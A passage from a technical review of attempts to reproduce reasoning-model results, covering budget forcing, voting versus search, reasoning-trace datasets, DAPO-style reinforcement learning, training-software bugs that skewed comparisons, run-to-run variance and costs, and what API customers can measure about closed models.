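| Blocked it twice, inserted "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
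| Final published setting, with "Wait" | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one question on AIME. On GPQA, all three words gave the same gain of four questions out of 198, and on MATH-500 none of them helped. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for these small differences.

The published AIME curve rises clearly before levelling off at about six forced continuations, but much of that rise comes from the left-hand points, where the software instead cuts the model off early. The model does badly there because it has to answer after a small part of its usual reasoning. Forcing the model to continue past its natural stopping place accounts for only the last two AIME questions gained. The paper calls this the first reproduction of OpenAI's scaling curves, but nobody can check whether the two curves have the same slope because OpenAI's compute axis has no numbers.

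The group also tried setting a length limit in the prompt. The model kept to a token limit only 40% of the time. When given a step limit, it wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed.

In one of their comparisons, they sampled answers repeatedly until one came in under a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In an example they inspected, the model found the right approach immediately under the 4,000-token limit, but under the 8,000-token limit it backtracked a lot and got the question wrong. They suspect that a short trace often means the model started with a good approach, while a long one often means it made mistakes and had to go back.

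### Do longer traces help?

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the same question on R1 and three of its distilled versions, on Alibaba's QwQ, and on LIMO, a model that learned to reason from a small set of traces. They sampled five answers to each test question and ranked them by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. Among questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the correct answers were shorter on average for every model on all four tests. The group checked that the length limit of about 32,000 tokens wasn't the cause.

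This agrees with the result from *s1* about sampling under a length limit. Both results compare answers that the model wrote freely, so neither shows that length causes the errors. A model that picks a bad approach has to back out of it, which makes the trace longer and the answer more likely to be wrong, and cutting the trace short wouldn't fix the approach.

Zeng and colleagues then made the models continue their solutions, which is closer to budget forcing. They removed the final answer from each solution, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned a higher probability, and repeated this 40 times on 90 AIME questions.

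| Model | Accuracy over 40 forced continuations | Share of revisions that kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B | Rose at first, then fluctuated | 72% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Rose at first, then fluctuated | 70% |
| LIMO | Rose at first, then fluctuated | 54% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Fell | 58% |
| QwQ | Fell | 32% |

The models corrected fewer than 10% of their wrong answers. Gains stopped after about ten continuations. QwQ changed its wrong answers more often than the others did, but mostly to other wrong answers, and it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

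The two papers' data mostly agree, although their headline claims conflict. In both, several models of 14 billion parameters or more gained a little from the first few forced continuations and then stopped improving. The main difference is that Zeng and colleagues also tested models that got worse. The *s1* results alone gave no reason to expect that the method would help QwQ, because the paper tested only its own model.

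Zeng and colleagues also found that, for the same number of tokens, writing new answers produced at least one correct answer more often than revising an old one. This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, whose revision model did slightly better with sequential attempts than with independent ones, but the two setups differed. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned their model to revise and chose among all its attempts. Zeng and colleagues used models without that training and, when measuring accuracy, submitted the last revision even if an earlier one was right.

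Their own remedy was a majority vote that favours short answers. If $c$ solutions share an answer and their average length is $l$ tokens, the answer gets a score of $c/\log l$. This changes few decisions. If five solutions agree on one answer and four on another, and the four average 3,000 tokens, the five would have to average about 22,000 tokens before the four won. With 16 answers per question, the rule changed AIME accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.2 points compared with an ordinary vote, and lowered it slightly for two of the five models. The paper calls this a significant improvement, which is too strong.

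The link between short answers and correct ones also weakens in newer models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares short and long answers to the same questions. R1's short answers were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Qwen3-32B's were more accurate on easy questions (75% against 63%) but much less accurate on hard ones (22% against 45%). The paper uses these differences to group models into "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" types, and attributes them to how developers trained the models. The evidence for this grouping is uneven. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 counts as long-horizon because its long answers were more accurate on hard questions, but only by one percentage point (34% against 33%).

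Training can also make longer reasoning more accurate. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason at length, summarizing along the way. On a set of olympiad questions, one 256,000-token line of reasoning was clearly more accurate than a vote over 16 lines of 16,000 tokens each, which use the same total. That comparison covers only one way of dividing the tokens. Similarly, Hariri and colleagues found that a single gpt-oss answer at the high effort setting was right more than twice as often as one at the low setting. In both cases the developers had trained the model to use the extra length, whereas budget forcing makes a model continue when it was about to stop.

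According to Agarwal and colleagues, Gema and colleagues (2025) studied inverse scaling, in which longer reasoning does harm, using artificial tasks such as counting objects in a description full of distracting details or predicting a number from data that contain a misleading correlation. Longer reasoning could strengthen the model's mistakes and lower its accuracy. Gema's group chose tasks that might expose the problem, so their results show that it can happen but don't show how often it happens on contest mathematics. These results don't contradict the gains in *s1*, which came from different questions and a different way of lengthening the trace.

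### Guessing how o1 worked

While Snell and colleagues and Hugging Face studied search as a method in its own right, other groups used it to guess at how o1 worked. Muennighoff and colleagues list several of these attempts, some based on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and searches further in the branches whose completions turn out well.

The best known was *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), by Qin and colleagues, who published progress reports as they worked. In the first, they searched for solutions to each problem and wrote out the whole search, including wrong turns, as one long text for a model to learn from. For the second, published that November with a subtitle beginning "Surpassing o1-preview through simple distillation", they trained a model on text written by o1 itself. That can produce high test scores, but it can't show how OpenAI got o1 to reason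 that way.

DeepSeek's R1 then reached about the same level as o1 with reinforcement learning and no search at test time. This shows that a group can match o1's scores without search, though OpenAI hasn't published its procedure and may still have used search. Zeng and Cheng, who led the 2024 roadmap that assumed o1 relied on search, published tests of R1 and QwQ two months later. They report that these models lengthen their solutions mainly by revising their own work in a single trace.

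Search could still improve a reasoning model's results. Muennighoff and colleagues ran 16 parallel attempts with their s1 model and compared majority voting with REBASE, a tree search guided by a 34-billion-parameter process reward model. The tree search scaled better than either voting or asking for one longer trace. The longer trace failed on 12 of the 30 AIME questions because it exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Their chart omits the reward model's compute.

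The same paper argues that sequential reasoning is more effective than parallel sampling, but its evidence is a comparison between two different models. A vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match s1, which had been trained on reasoning traces. The result is better evidence for the effect of that training than for the advantage of one long answer over many short ones.

### Comparing methods under the same conditions

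Each of these rebuilds used its own models, prompts and questions, so a difference between two papers' results could come from any of these. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight open-weight models on the same set of questions, with eight answers per question for each method. They tested majority voting, a vote among only the shortest answers, a vote among only the longest, and beam search. The table pools their results on AIME 2024 and the two 2025 AIME exams.

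| Model | Majority vote | Shortest answers | Longest answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 51 of 60 | 24 | 47 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49 | 46 | 48 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B | 49 | 45 | 41 | 41 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 42 | 39 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 39 | 39 | 39 | 18 |
| DAPO-32B | 30 | 27 | 25 | not run |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 23 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

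Majority voting was best or tied for best with every model. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and many of the gaps are only a few questions, but chance is unlikely to favour the same method so consistently. The authors recommend voting over many answers when compute is plentiful. With less compute, they recommend taking the answer that finishes first for some models and generating a single ordinary answer for others.

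Beam search did badly here, and wider beams made it worse or brought no benefit. Hugging Face used the same name for a different method, so the two results don't conflict. Agarwal and colleagues accessed the model through a company's service and couldn't attach a process reward model, so their beam search kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. *Refining Over Resampling* used the same kind of beam search as a baseline and warns that it is weak for reasoning because it doesn't search over whole solutions.

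Some of the paper's other conclusions depend on its settings. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a limit of 5,000 tokens, and the longest of its eight answers averaged about 5,700 tokens. Many answers therefore probably hit the limit, which would make long answers look worse than they are. The token counts for the shortest-answer method also look too low. With Qwen3-32B, the method stopped after about 3,500 tokens, by which point eight answers generated in parallel would have produced about 28,000. The paper reports a total of 3,900, which seems to leave out the answers that the software abandoned.

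Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the best method doesn't depend on how hard the question is, the opposite of what Snell and colleagues found. Agarwal and colleagues split questions into two groups by the average accuracy of all eight models, while Snell and colleagues used five groups based on one model's own success rate. The two studies also compared different methods, so voting could be the best method tested in one study at every difficulty level, and a guided search tested in the other could still beat it on medium questions.

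In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) used a stricter design to compare methods in which a model reviews its own work. Mirzaei rebuilt Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer; Reflexion, in which it tries again if it judges its answer wrong; a debate between three copies of the model; and several simpler methods. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

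For each question, Mirzaei first generated 16 ordinary answers and used them to measure the accuracy of majority voting with 1 to 16 answers. Mirzaei then tested whether each method was more accurate than voting with the same number of generated tokens. For example, Self-Refine with the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1,436 tokens per GSM8K question and got 83.3% right, while voting with that many tokens got 88.1%.

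None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable gain over voting, and ten showed a reliable loss after correcting for the number of methods tested. In five of the six combinations of model and test, Self-Refine used roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single answer at temperature zero but scored exactly the same, because its rewriting either left the answers unchanged or broke as many as it fixed.

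Mirzaei isolated the judging step by comparing two ways to select from the same eight answers. Either the model read all eight and picked the best, or a program counted votes.

| Model and test | Model picks | Program counts votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 points |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
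| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The losses at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be chance. The smallest model did poorly partly because it chose the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time. A better prompt might help, and Mirzaei released every generated answer so that others can try one. These results are for a model that wasn't trained as a judge, so they don't count against the trained scoring models that Snell and colleagues and Hugging Face used.

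When Mirzaei rebuilt Reflexion, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answer correct on every question, so it never tried again. The method became a single answer with an extra check, which made it look efficient, and the final score alone would have hidden this failure. Mirzaei added a version that always retries, and it was reliably worse than voting in four of the six settings. Mirzaei notes that this version isn't the published method, and that different wording in the judging prompt might have triggered more retries.

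Mirzaei ran each method once, so the intervals cover the choice of questions but not variation between runs. The study also provides little evidence about large reasoning models. A comparison by Hariri and colleagues, on 186 recent contest questions, is more relevant to those models. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open-weight model, rate each of 80 stored answers separately for understanding, validity of the reasoning and support for the conclusion, without seeing the official answer.

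| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Highest-rated of 80 | At least one of 80 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 32.90% | 58.06% | 72.58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 62.80% | 75.81% | 91.94% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 73.03% | 81.72% | 93.55% |

Here a capable model did well as a judge, even without special training. It raised the low-effort score by 25 points and the high-effort score by almost 9. The judge was less reliable on its own model's answers, with an AUC of 0.744 on Qwen's answers and 0.876 on those from gpt-oss. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Among Qwen3.6's own answers, the highest-rated one was right 86.56% of the time, and at least one was right 94.62% of the time.

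## Training a reasoning model again from released data and recipes

Outsiders can rebuild beam search or budget forcing without knowing how the underlying model learned to reason, but to check how it learned, they have to train a model again. DeepSeek withheld most of R1's training data, so some replication groups collect reasoning traces from R1 or a similar model and fine-tune a smaller model to imitate them. Others run the reinforcement learning themselves on public problems with known answers.

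### How groups make public trace datasets

Most groups collect questions, remove duplicates and overlaps with common tests, have a stronger model (the teacher) write a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, then check the answers and filter what is left.

s1K, the set behind s1, shrank a great deal along the way. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from NuminaMath, and had Google's Gemini write the traces. Failed requests to Gemini cost them 4,913 questions, and formatting faults such as references to missing images cost another 2,535. They then gave each question to two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and dropped every question that either model got right. That left 24,496. To choose among these, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring long traces, until they had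 1,000 questions in 50 subjects. None of these filters checks whether Gemini's answer is correct.

The LIMO team was even more selective. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, they started from tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small Qwen model could solve within a few attempts. They collected solutions from human experts and several models, then used fixed rules and a language model to pick the best ones, which left 817 questions. Hugging Face instead kept 220,000 problems for OpenR1-Math-220k and had R1 answer each one two to four times, so that at least one trace per problem would be correct. Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, checked most of the answers, and a Llama model judged 12% of the samples.

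Bespoke-Stratos, a set of about 17,000 traces, retains 73% of R1's mathematical solutions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. Comparing answers by fixed rules would have kept only 25%. R1 is unlikely to have been wrong on three-quarters of the questions, so the rules were probably rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form.

| Set | Examples | Teacher | Check on the answers | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
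|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 (s1K with R1's traces) | 1,000 | R1 | None | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | People and several models | Rules and a language model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | R1 | Language model for mathematics and puzzles, tests for code, none for science | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 problems | R1 | Math-Verify and a language model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 40.0% |
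| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | None | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | 53.3% |

These scores can't be used to rank the sets, because each group ran its own tests and the starting models differ. The OpenR1 score also comes from a better-quality part of the set, with 94,000 problems. The first three rows share a starting model. Among them, the model trained on 114,000 traces scored 11 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on 1,000, and slightly lower on AIME 2025. The AIME 2024 gap is three or four questions, which could be luck, or the larger set could have contained problems close to those on that exam.

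Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 of their examples was hardly better than training on the 1,000 they selected. Choosing 1,000 at random, or only by trace length or subject diversity, lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 30% on average. Their starting model had 32 billion parameters and was already good at mathematics. The OpenThoughts project found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving on many tests at a million examples.

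### The OpenThoughts experiments

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning traces, changing one step at a time. For each experiment they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They carried the best-scoring option into the next step, or a nearly equal one if it was easier to scale. They kept four other tests, including AIME 2025, out of these decisions.

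| Step | Option that did better | Compared with | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a source of questions (code) | Code-golf puzzles from StackExchange | A set of database queries, the weakest source | 17.2 points |
| Filter the questions (code) | Keep those a language model rates hardest | Random choice | About 6 |
| Mix sources (code) | The best two | The best sixteen | 4.9 |
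| Filter the questions (mathematics) | Keep those that get the longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | Random choice | About 4 |
| Choose a teacher (code) | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 |
| Answer each question repeatedly (science) | 16 answers | One answer | 1.2 |
| Filter the answers (mathematics) | Random choice | Keep those that a GPT model verifies | 1.6 |

The choice of questions mattered most, and no later step made a difference as large as the 17-point gap between question sources. That gap slightly exaggerates the effect because it compares the best source with an obviously unsuitable one, and the top three code sources were within 1.1 points of each other. Using several answers per question added little at a fixed dataset size, but it let the team make a much larger dataset from the same questions.

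The differences of one or two points are less certain. The paper's standard errors, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 points, come from testing each trained model several times, and retraining on the same data would add variation. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with longer appendices, mentions that retrained models fluctuated but doesn't give the size of the fluctuation. Because each step built on earlier choices, the experiments also don't show whether a rejected source would have been chosen with a different teacher.

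The finding that verifying answers doesn't help may apply only to small models. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on OpenThoughts-114k with and without verification. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 when trained on unverified data and 41.9 when trained on verified data, while the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1 and 64.5. Someone who applies the published recipe to a larger model should test verification again.

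The result of another comparison depended on the program that graded the test. The team filtered the same dataset in two ways, once with a language model and once with Math-Verify, and trained a model on each version. On MATH-500, the model trained on the Math-Verify data scored 29 points lower than the other (55.0% against 84.4%) when the usual grading program extracted the answers, but only 7 points lower (82.2% against 89.0%) when Math-Verify extracted them.

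QwQ's traces produced better students than R1's, even though R1 scores higher than QwQ on most of the code and science tests. The team saw the same pattern when a model trained on s1K traces rewritten by Claude 3.7 did worse than one trained on R1's. Another teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, looked much worse than it probably was. It often leaves out the tags that mark where code begins, and the evaluation program counts untagged code as wrong. Its student scored 0.5 on code, presumably because it had learned to leave them out too. The student was also weaker in mathematics and science, so the missing tags don't explain the whole gap.

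For the final set, OpenThoughts3, the team chose about 75,000 questions and had QwQ answer each one 16 times, which gave 1.2 million examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these produced OpenThinker3-7B. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, averaged over ten runs, compared with 8.0% for the starting model and 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. AceReason-7B, which was trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 50.7%, a difference of less than one question. The recipe also improved a model from another family. Training on 100,000 of the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025, and Qwen from 8.0% to 41.0%.

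Guha and colleagues released the data and models, and consider their published code, prompts and settings enough for anyone to reproduce the datasets. It is unclear whether an outside group has rebuilt the whole result. Repeating the 100,000-example run and comparing its scores with the published ones would be a partial check, and should take roughly a twelfth of the full run's training compute.

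Training a model to reason can also make it more likely to give harmful answers, which accuracy tests alone would miss. The team gave the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful. The share was 14.5% for the starting model and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B, whose training data contained nothing on safety. The share had risen with each OpenThinker generation. DeepSeek's distilled model scored 30.5%, so the problem isn't specific to this project.

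### One loop of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only problems with answers that a program can check, not reasoning traces. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open system of this kind.

1. The program draws 512 problems, and the model writes 16 answers to each, or 8,192 in all.
2. A checker extracts the final answer from each attempt and gives it +1 if it is right and −1 if not.
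3. The program compares each answer with the other 15 to the same problem, using the same formula as DeepSeek's GRPO.
4. It takes the answers 512 at a time and adjusts the model's weights after each batch, making the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The updated model starts again on a new set of problems.

The checker has to be reliable, because the model learns from its marks even when they are wrong. The team therefore had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new version asked for $a+b+c$. This gave them 17,000 problems, which they released with the code.

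The DAPO team first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model, so its paper had probably left out something important. The team closed the gap by adding five changes, one at a time.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit, instead of marking them wrong | 36% |
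| + let a token's probability rise by up to 28% in a round, instead of 20% | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + weight every token equally, instead of every answer | 42% |
| + skip problems that the model gets always right or always wrong | 50% |

The second change helps rare tokens. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 in one round, so the model is slow to adopt unusual steps and its answers become nearly identical. The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The last change removes problems that give GRPO no signal and draws new ones until the batch is full.

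Each score averages 32 answers per question, but the table doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs. The total gain of 20 points is too large to be due to chance, but the steps of one to three points could be. Adding the changes in a different order might also have altered how much each one appeared to contribute. All the scores come from AIME 2024, the test on which the team reports its final result. Tu and colleagues independently confirmed the released model's score, but not how much each change contributed.

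### What the other replications found

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues started from the same model but used PPO instead of GRPO, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no special changes. They found training stable at every model size they tried and reported better results than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The DAPO team, by contrast, had seen answers become nearly identical with both plain PPO and plain GRPO.

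Two differences in the setups may explain this. Hu and colleagues used 129,000 problems and updated the model once per round, while the DAPO team used 17,000 problems and updated it 16 times per round. The limit on how far a token's probability can move has no effect on the first update, because no probability has moved yet. Raising that limit would therefore have made no difference to Open-Reasoner-Zero.

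Hu and colleagues also say that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, which isn't the same as a tenth of the compute. Each of their steps used 64 answers to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 answers, which makes about 9.8 million over the 1,200 steps of the 32-billion-parameter run. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. If DeepSeek trained its Qwen model with similar settings, Open-Reasoner-Zero used more answers than DeepSeek did. DAPO's claim to need half of DeepSeek's steps is a fairer comparison, since its steps also used 512 answers, although the comparison leaves out the answers that DAPO's program generated and skipped.

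Both projects, like most others, started from Qwen2.5. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) repeated this kind of training on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral models, and found that their behavior during training varied. It warns that Qwen2.5 may be a poor guide to other models because it already follows instructions and checks its own work before any reinforcement learning.

DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues released in 2025, shows how a group with less hardware can do this kind of training. They started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which had already learned from R1's traces, and trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems. To save compute, they first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and 24,000. According to the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the AIME 2024 score rose from 33% to 38% and 43% over the three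 stages. The group released the data, code and training logs. Anyone repeating the work also needs the group's version of the training software, which Berkeley Sky Computing Lab's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (2025) describes as a heavily modified copy of the public library verl.

The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce* reports a separately retrained copy that scored 40.4% on AIME 2024, against 43.1% for the original, and 87.9% on MATH-500, against 87.8%. The AIME difference is less than one question, so the recipe appears to give a similar model. However, the original weights scored roughly five or six points below the published score in re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues. A retrained copy can match a published score that is a few points too high if both groups test their models in the same way.

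Later groups have reused these parts. The DeepCoder project adopted two of DAPO's changes, ignoring answers that hit the length limit and raising the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. Zeng and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR's problems in their 2026 work on shortening reasoning traces. Developers are also applying reinforcement learning to much larger base models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) scales it to a trillion parameters.

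### Two software errors that favoured newer methods

By 2026, many groups were combining training on traces with reinforcement learning, usually in that order. Newer "mixed-policy" methods do both together. LUFFY puts R1's traces among the model's own answers during reinforcement learning. ReLIFT alternates between the two, using traces for problems the model can't solve. The groups behind such methods reported better scores than the usual order gave.

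In April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, showed that errors in shared training software had lowered the scores of the older approach. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, here means training on traces.)

The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into limited memory. When a batch of examples is too big for a GPU, the software splits it into smaller pieces. It computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change, for each piece and adds these up before updating the weights once. To save GPU memory, a user can keep the optimizer, which updates the weights, in the computer's ordinary memory, but the gradients then have to be copied there. A code change in September 2024 made DeepSpeed copy them only after the first piece. With four pieces, three-quarters of the examples in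 each batch had no effect on the model.

Nothing crashed, and the model still learned from the remaining examples. The bug shifted the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and made the gradients too small, but both effects are hard to notice without a correct run for comparison. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bug by moving one line of code, and DeepSpeed has adopted the fix.

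The smaller error was in how OpenRLHF, a training program built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch contains 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another contains 9,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The average over all 10,000 tokens is 0.55. OpenRLHF would have averaged the two averages to get 0.75, giving each token in the short piece nine times the weight of a token in the long one. This does no harm in pretraining, where every piece has the same number of tokens, but reasoning traces vary greatly in length. LLaMA-Factory, another popular program, had the same error, and so did verl until November 2025.

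Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 of R1's traces with each error fixed in turn, using three seeds each time. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The averages for the mixed-policy methods use their authors' published scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training on traces, with both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
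| Averaging error fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer error fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both errors fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Training on traces in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed | 53.8 ± 0.1 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| LUFFY | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT and HPT | 53.8 each |
| SRFT | 55.9 |
| Training on traces in verl, then reinforcement learning | 58.9 |

The errors reversed the ranking. LUFFY, which needs reinforcement learning as well as traces, has a published score more than four points above the faulty baseline but more than one point below the corrected one. The optimizer error accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two baselines. The averaging error's effect on accuracy is too small to distinguish clearly from chance with three seeds.

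SRFT's baseline, which was trained on traces alone, used a learning rate one-tenth of the other groups' and differed in other settings too. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, the baseline averaged 48.3. With the usual settings it averaged 53.8, which cuts SRFT's advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Limozin and colleagues' main result is that training on traces followed by reinforcement learning beats the best mixed-policy method, SRFT, by 3.8 points on six mathematics tests. They measured their own method's score but copied SRFT's from its paper. They re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each because of the cost, and both scored below their published results. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower on the same six tests, so two groups' measurements of one method can differ by as much as the reported gap. If SRFT would also have scored lower in their setup, the true gap is wider than they reported.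 But SRFT did better on the three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more decisive. Training on traces and then with reinforcement learning gave an average score of 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. Llama rarely solves these problems at first, so reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reward until the model has learned from traces. The mixed-policy groups had reported that Llama couldn't follow the full instructions they gave Qwen, but with the corrected software it followed them without trouble.

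These experiments don't rule out that mixed training helps when added after proper training on traces, a combination none of the earlier groups had tried. Limozin and colleagues also couldn't confirm which software settings the ReLIFT and HPT groups had used for their baselines.

The same errors may have affected other research, since the optimizer error occurred in every program that used this DeepSpeed option. The OpenThoughts team trained with LLaMA-Factory and DeepSpeed but didn't move data out of GPU memory, so it avoided the larger error. The averaging error may have affected its scores, but it probably didn't affect the comparisons between its datasets, because every experiment used the same software.

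Software can also change a conclusion without containing an error. To save time, many groups use packing, which joins several training examples into one long sequence. Hugging Face's Open-R1 team found that packing made models worse, while the OpenThoughts team found no overall harm. The OpenThoughts team suspects that Hugging Face's software split long traces to fill the sequences, while LLaMA-Factory joins only short ones. Limozin and colleagues recommend training with two independently written programs and comparing the results, which exposed both errors in their own study. A short run is enough to compare the losses and gradients.

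### What a retraining costs and how much the results vary

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 traces | 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, about 7 GPU-hours |
| Traces for one OpenThoughts experiment (31,600 examples) | About $300 |
| Training DeepScaleR (1.5 billion parameters) | 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, or $4,500 |
| Copying R1's settings directly for a model of that size | At least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours (Luo and colleagues' estimate) |
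| Writing the 1.2 million OpenThoughts3 traces | 22,000 H100 GPU-hours |
| Training OpenThinker3-7B once | 25,000 A100 GPU-hours |
| Testing OpenThinker3-7B once | 32 GPU-hours |

At DeepScaleR's price of about $1.18 per GPU-hour, training OpenThinker3-7B once would cost about $30,000, and copying R1's settings for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would cost at least $83,000. Because testing costs far less than training, groups often average 10 or 32 test runs of one model but rarely train it twice.

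Limozin and colleagues ran the full training three times, each with a different seed. The average score over six mathematics tests had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points after training on traces and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. Scores on single tests varied more. After training on traces, the standard deviation was 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on GPQA Diamond. After a shorter reinforcement-learning stage, of 50 steps instead of 500, it was 2.7 on AIME 2024. Some of this variation comes from testing, though little of it does on AIME, where the models answered each question 32 times. With only three runs, these estimates are rough, and the true standard deviations could easily be half as large or several times larger.

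The formula for test runs also gives the number of training runs that a comparison needs. If AIME scores vary by 1.4 points between training runs, detecting a three-point difference between two recipes four times out of five takes about 4 runs of each. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 31 runs of each, which would cost about $140,000 per recipe at DeepScaleR's price. Many of the differences that guided OpenThoughts and DAPO were between one and three points.

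Results vary much more with some kinds of training. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four algorithms. With GRPO, random rewards raised the model's accuracy under one seed and lowered it under another, so a group that trained only once could have reported either result. PPO also changed accuracy considerably. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip their updates, left it about the same, as the theory predicts.

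To see whether language models were the cause, Oertell and colleagues tested GRPO without one, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, showed no such preference. A gain from GRPO can therefore come partly from the algorithm itself, and someone who repeats the training with another algorithm may not reproduce it.

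## Checking claims about models that are closed

Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training recipe for most of the strongest models. They can only pay to send questions to the company's service and record the responses.

### What a paying customer can measure

For each request, the customer can see the answer, the number of billed tokens, the price and the response time. The token count normally includes reasoning tokens, even when the company hides the reasoning.

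| Measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The answer | How many attempts the system made, and how it chose among them |
| Billed tokens | What the reasoning contained, and whether the count covers discarded attempts |
| Price | How much compute the provider used, since the company sets the price |
| Delay | How much work ran in parallel, and how long the request waited |

The provider also chooses the inference engine, and this choice alone can change a score by several points. Pape and colleagues counted 51 managed platforms that run models for customers, all of which keep their software private. Another 28 services are aggregators or routers, which can pass requests to other providers, so two requests for the same model may run on different software. A company can also update a model without changing its name. Requesting a dated version reduces this risk, but the customer still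 has to trust that the date refers to one fixed model.

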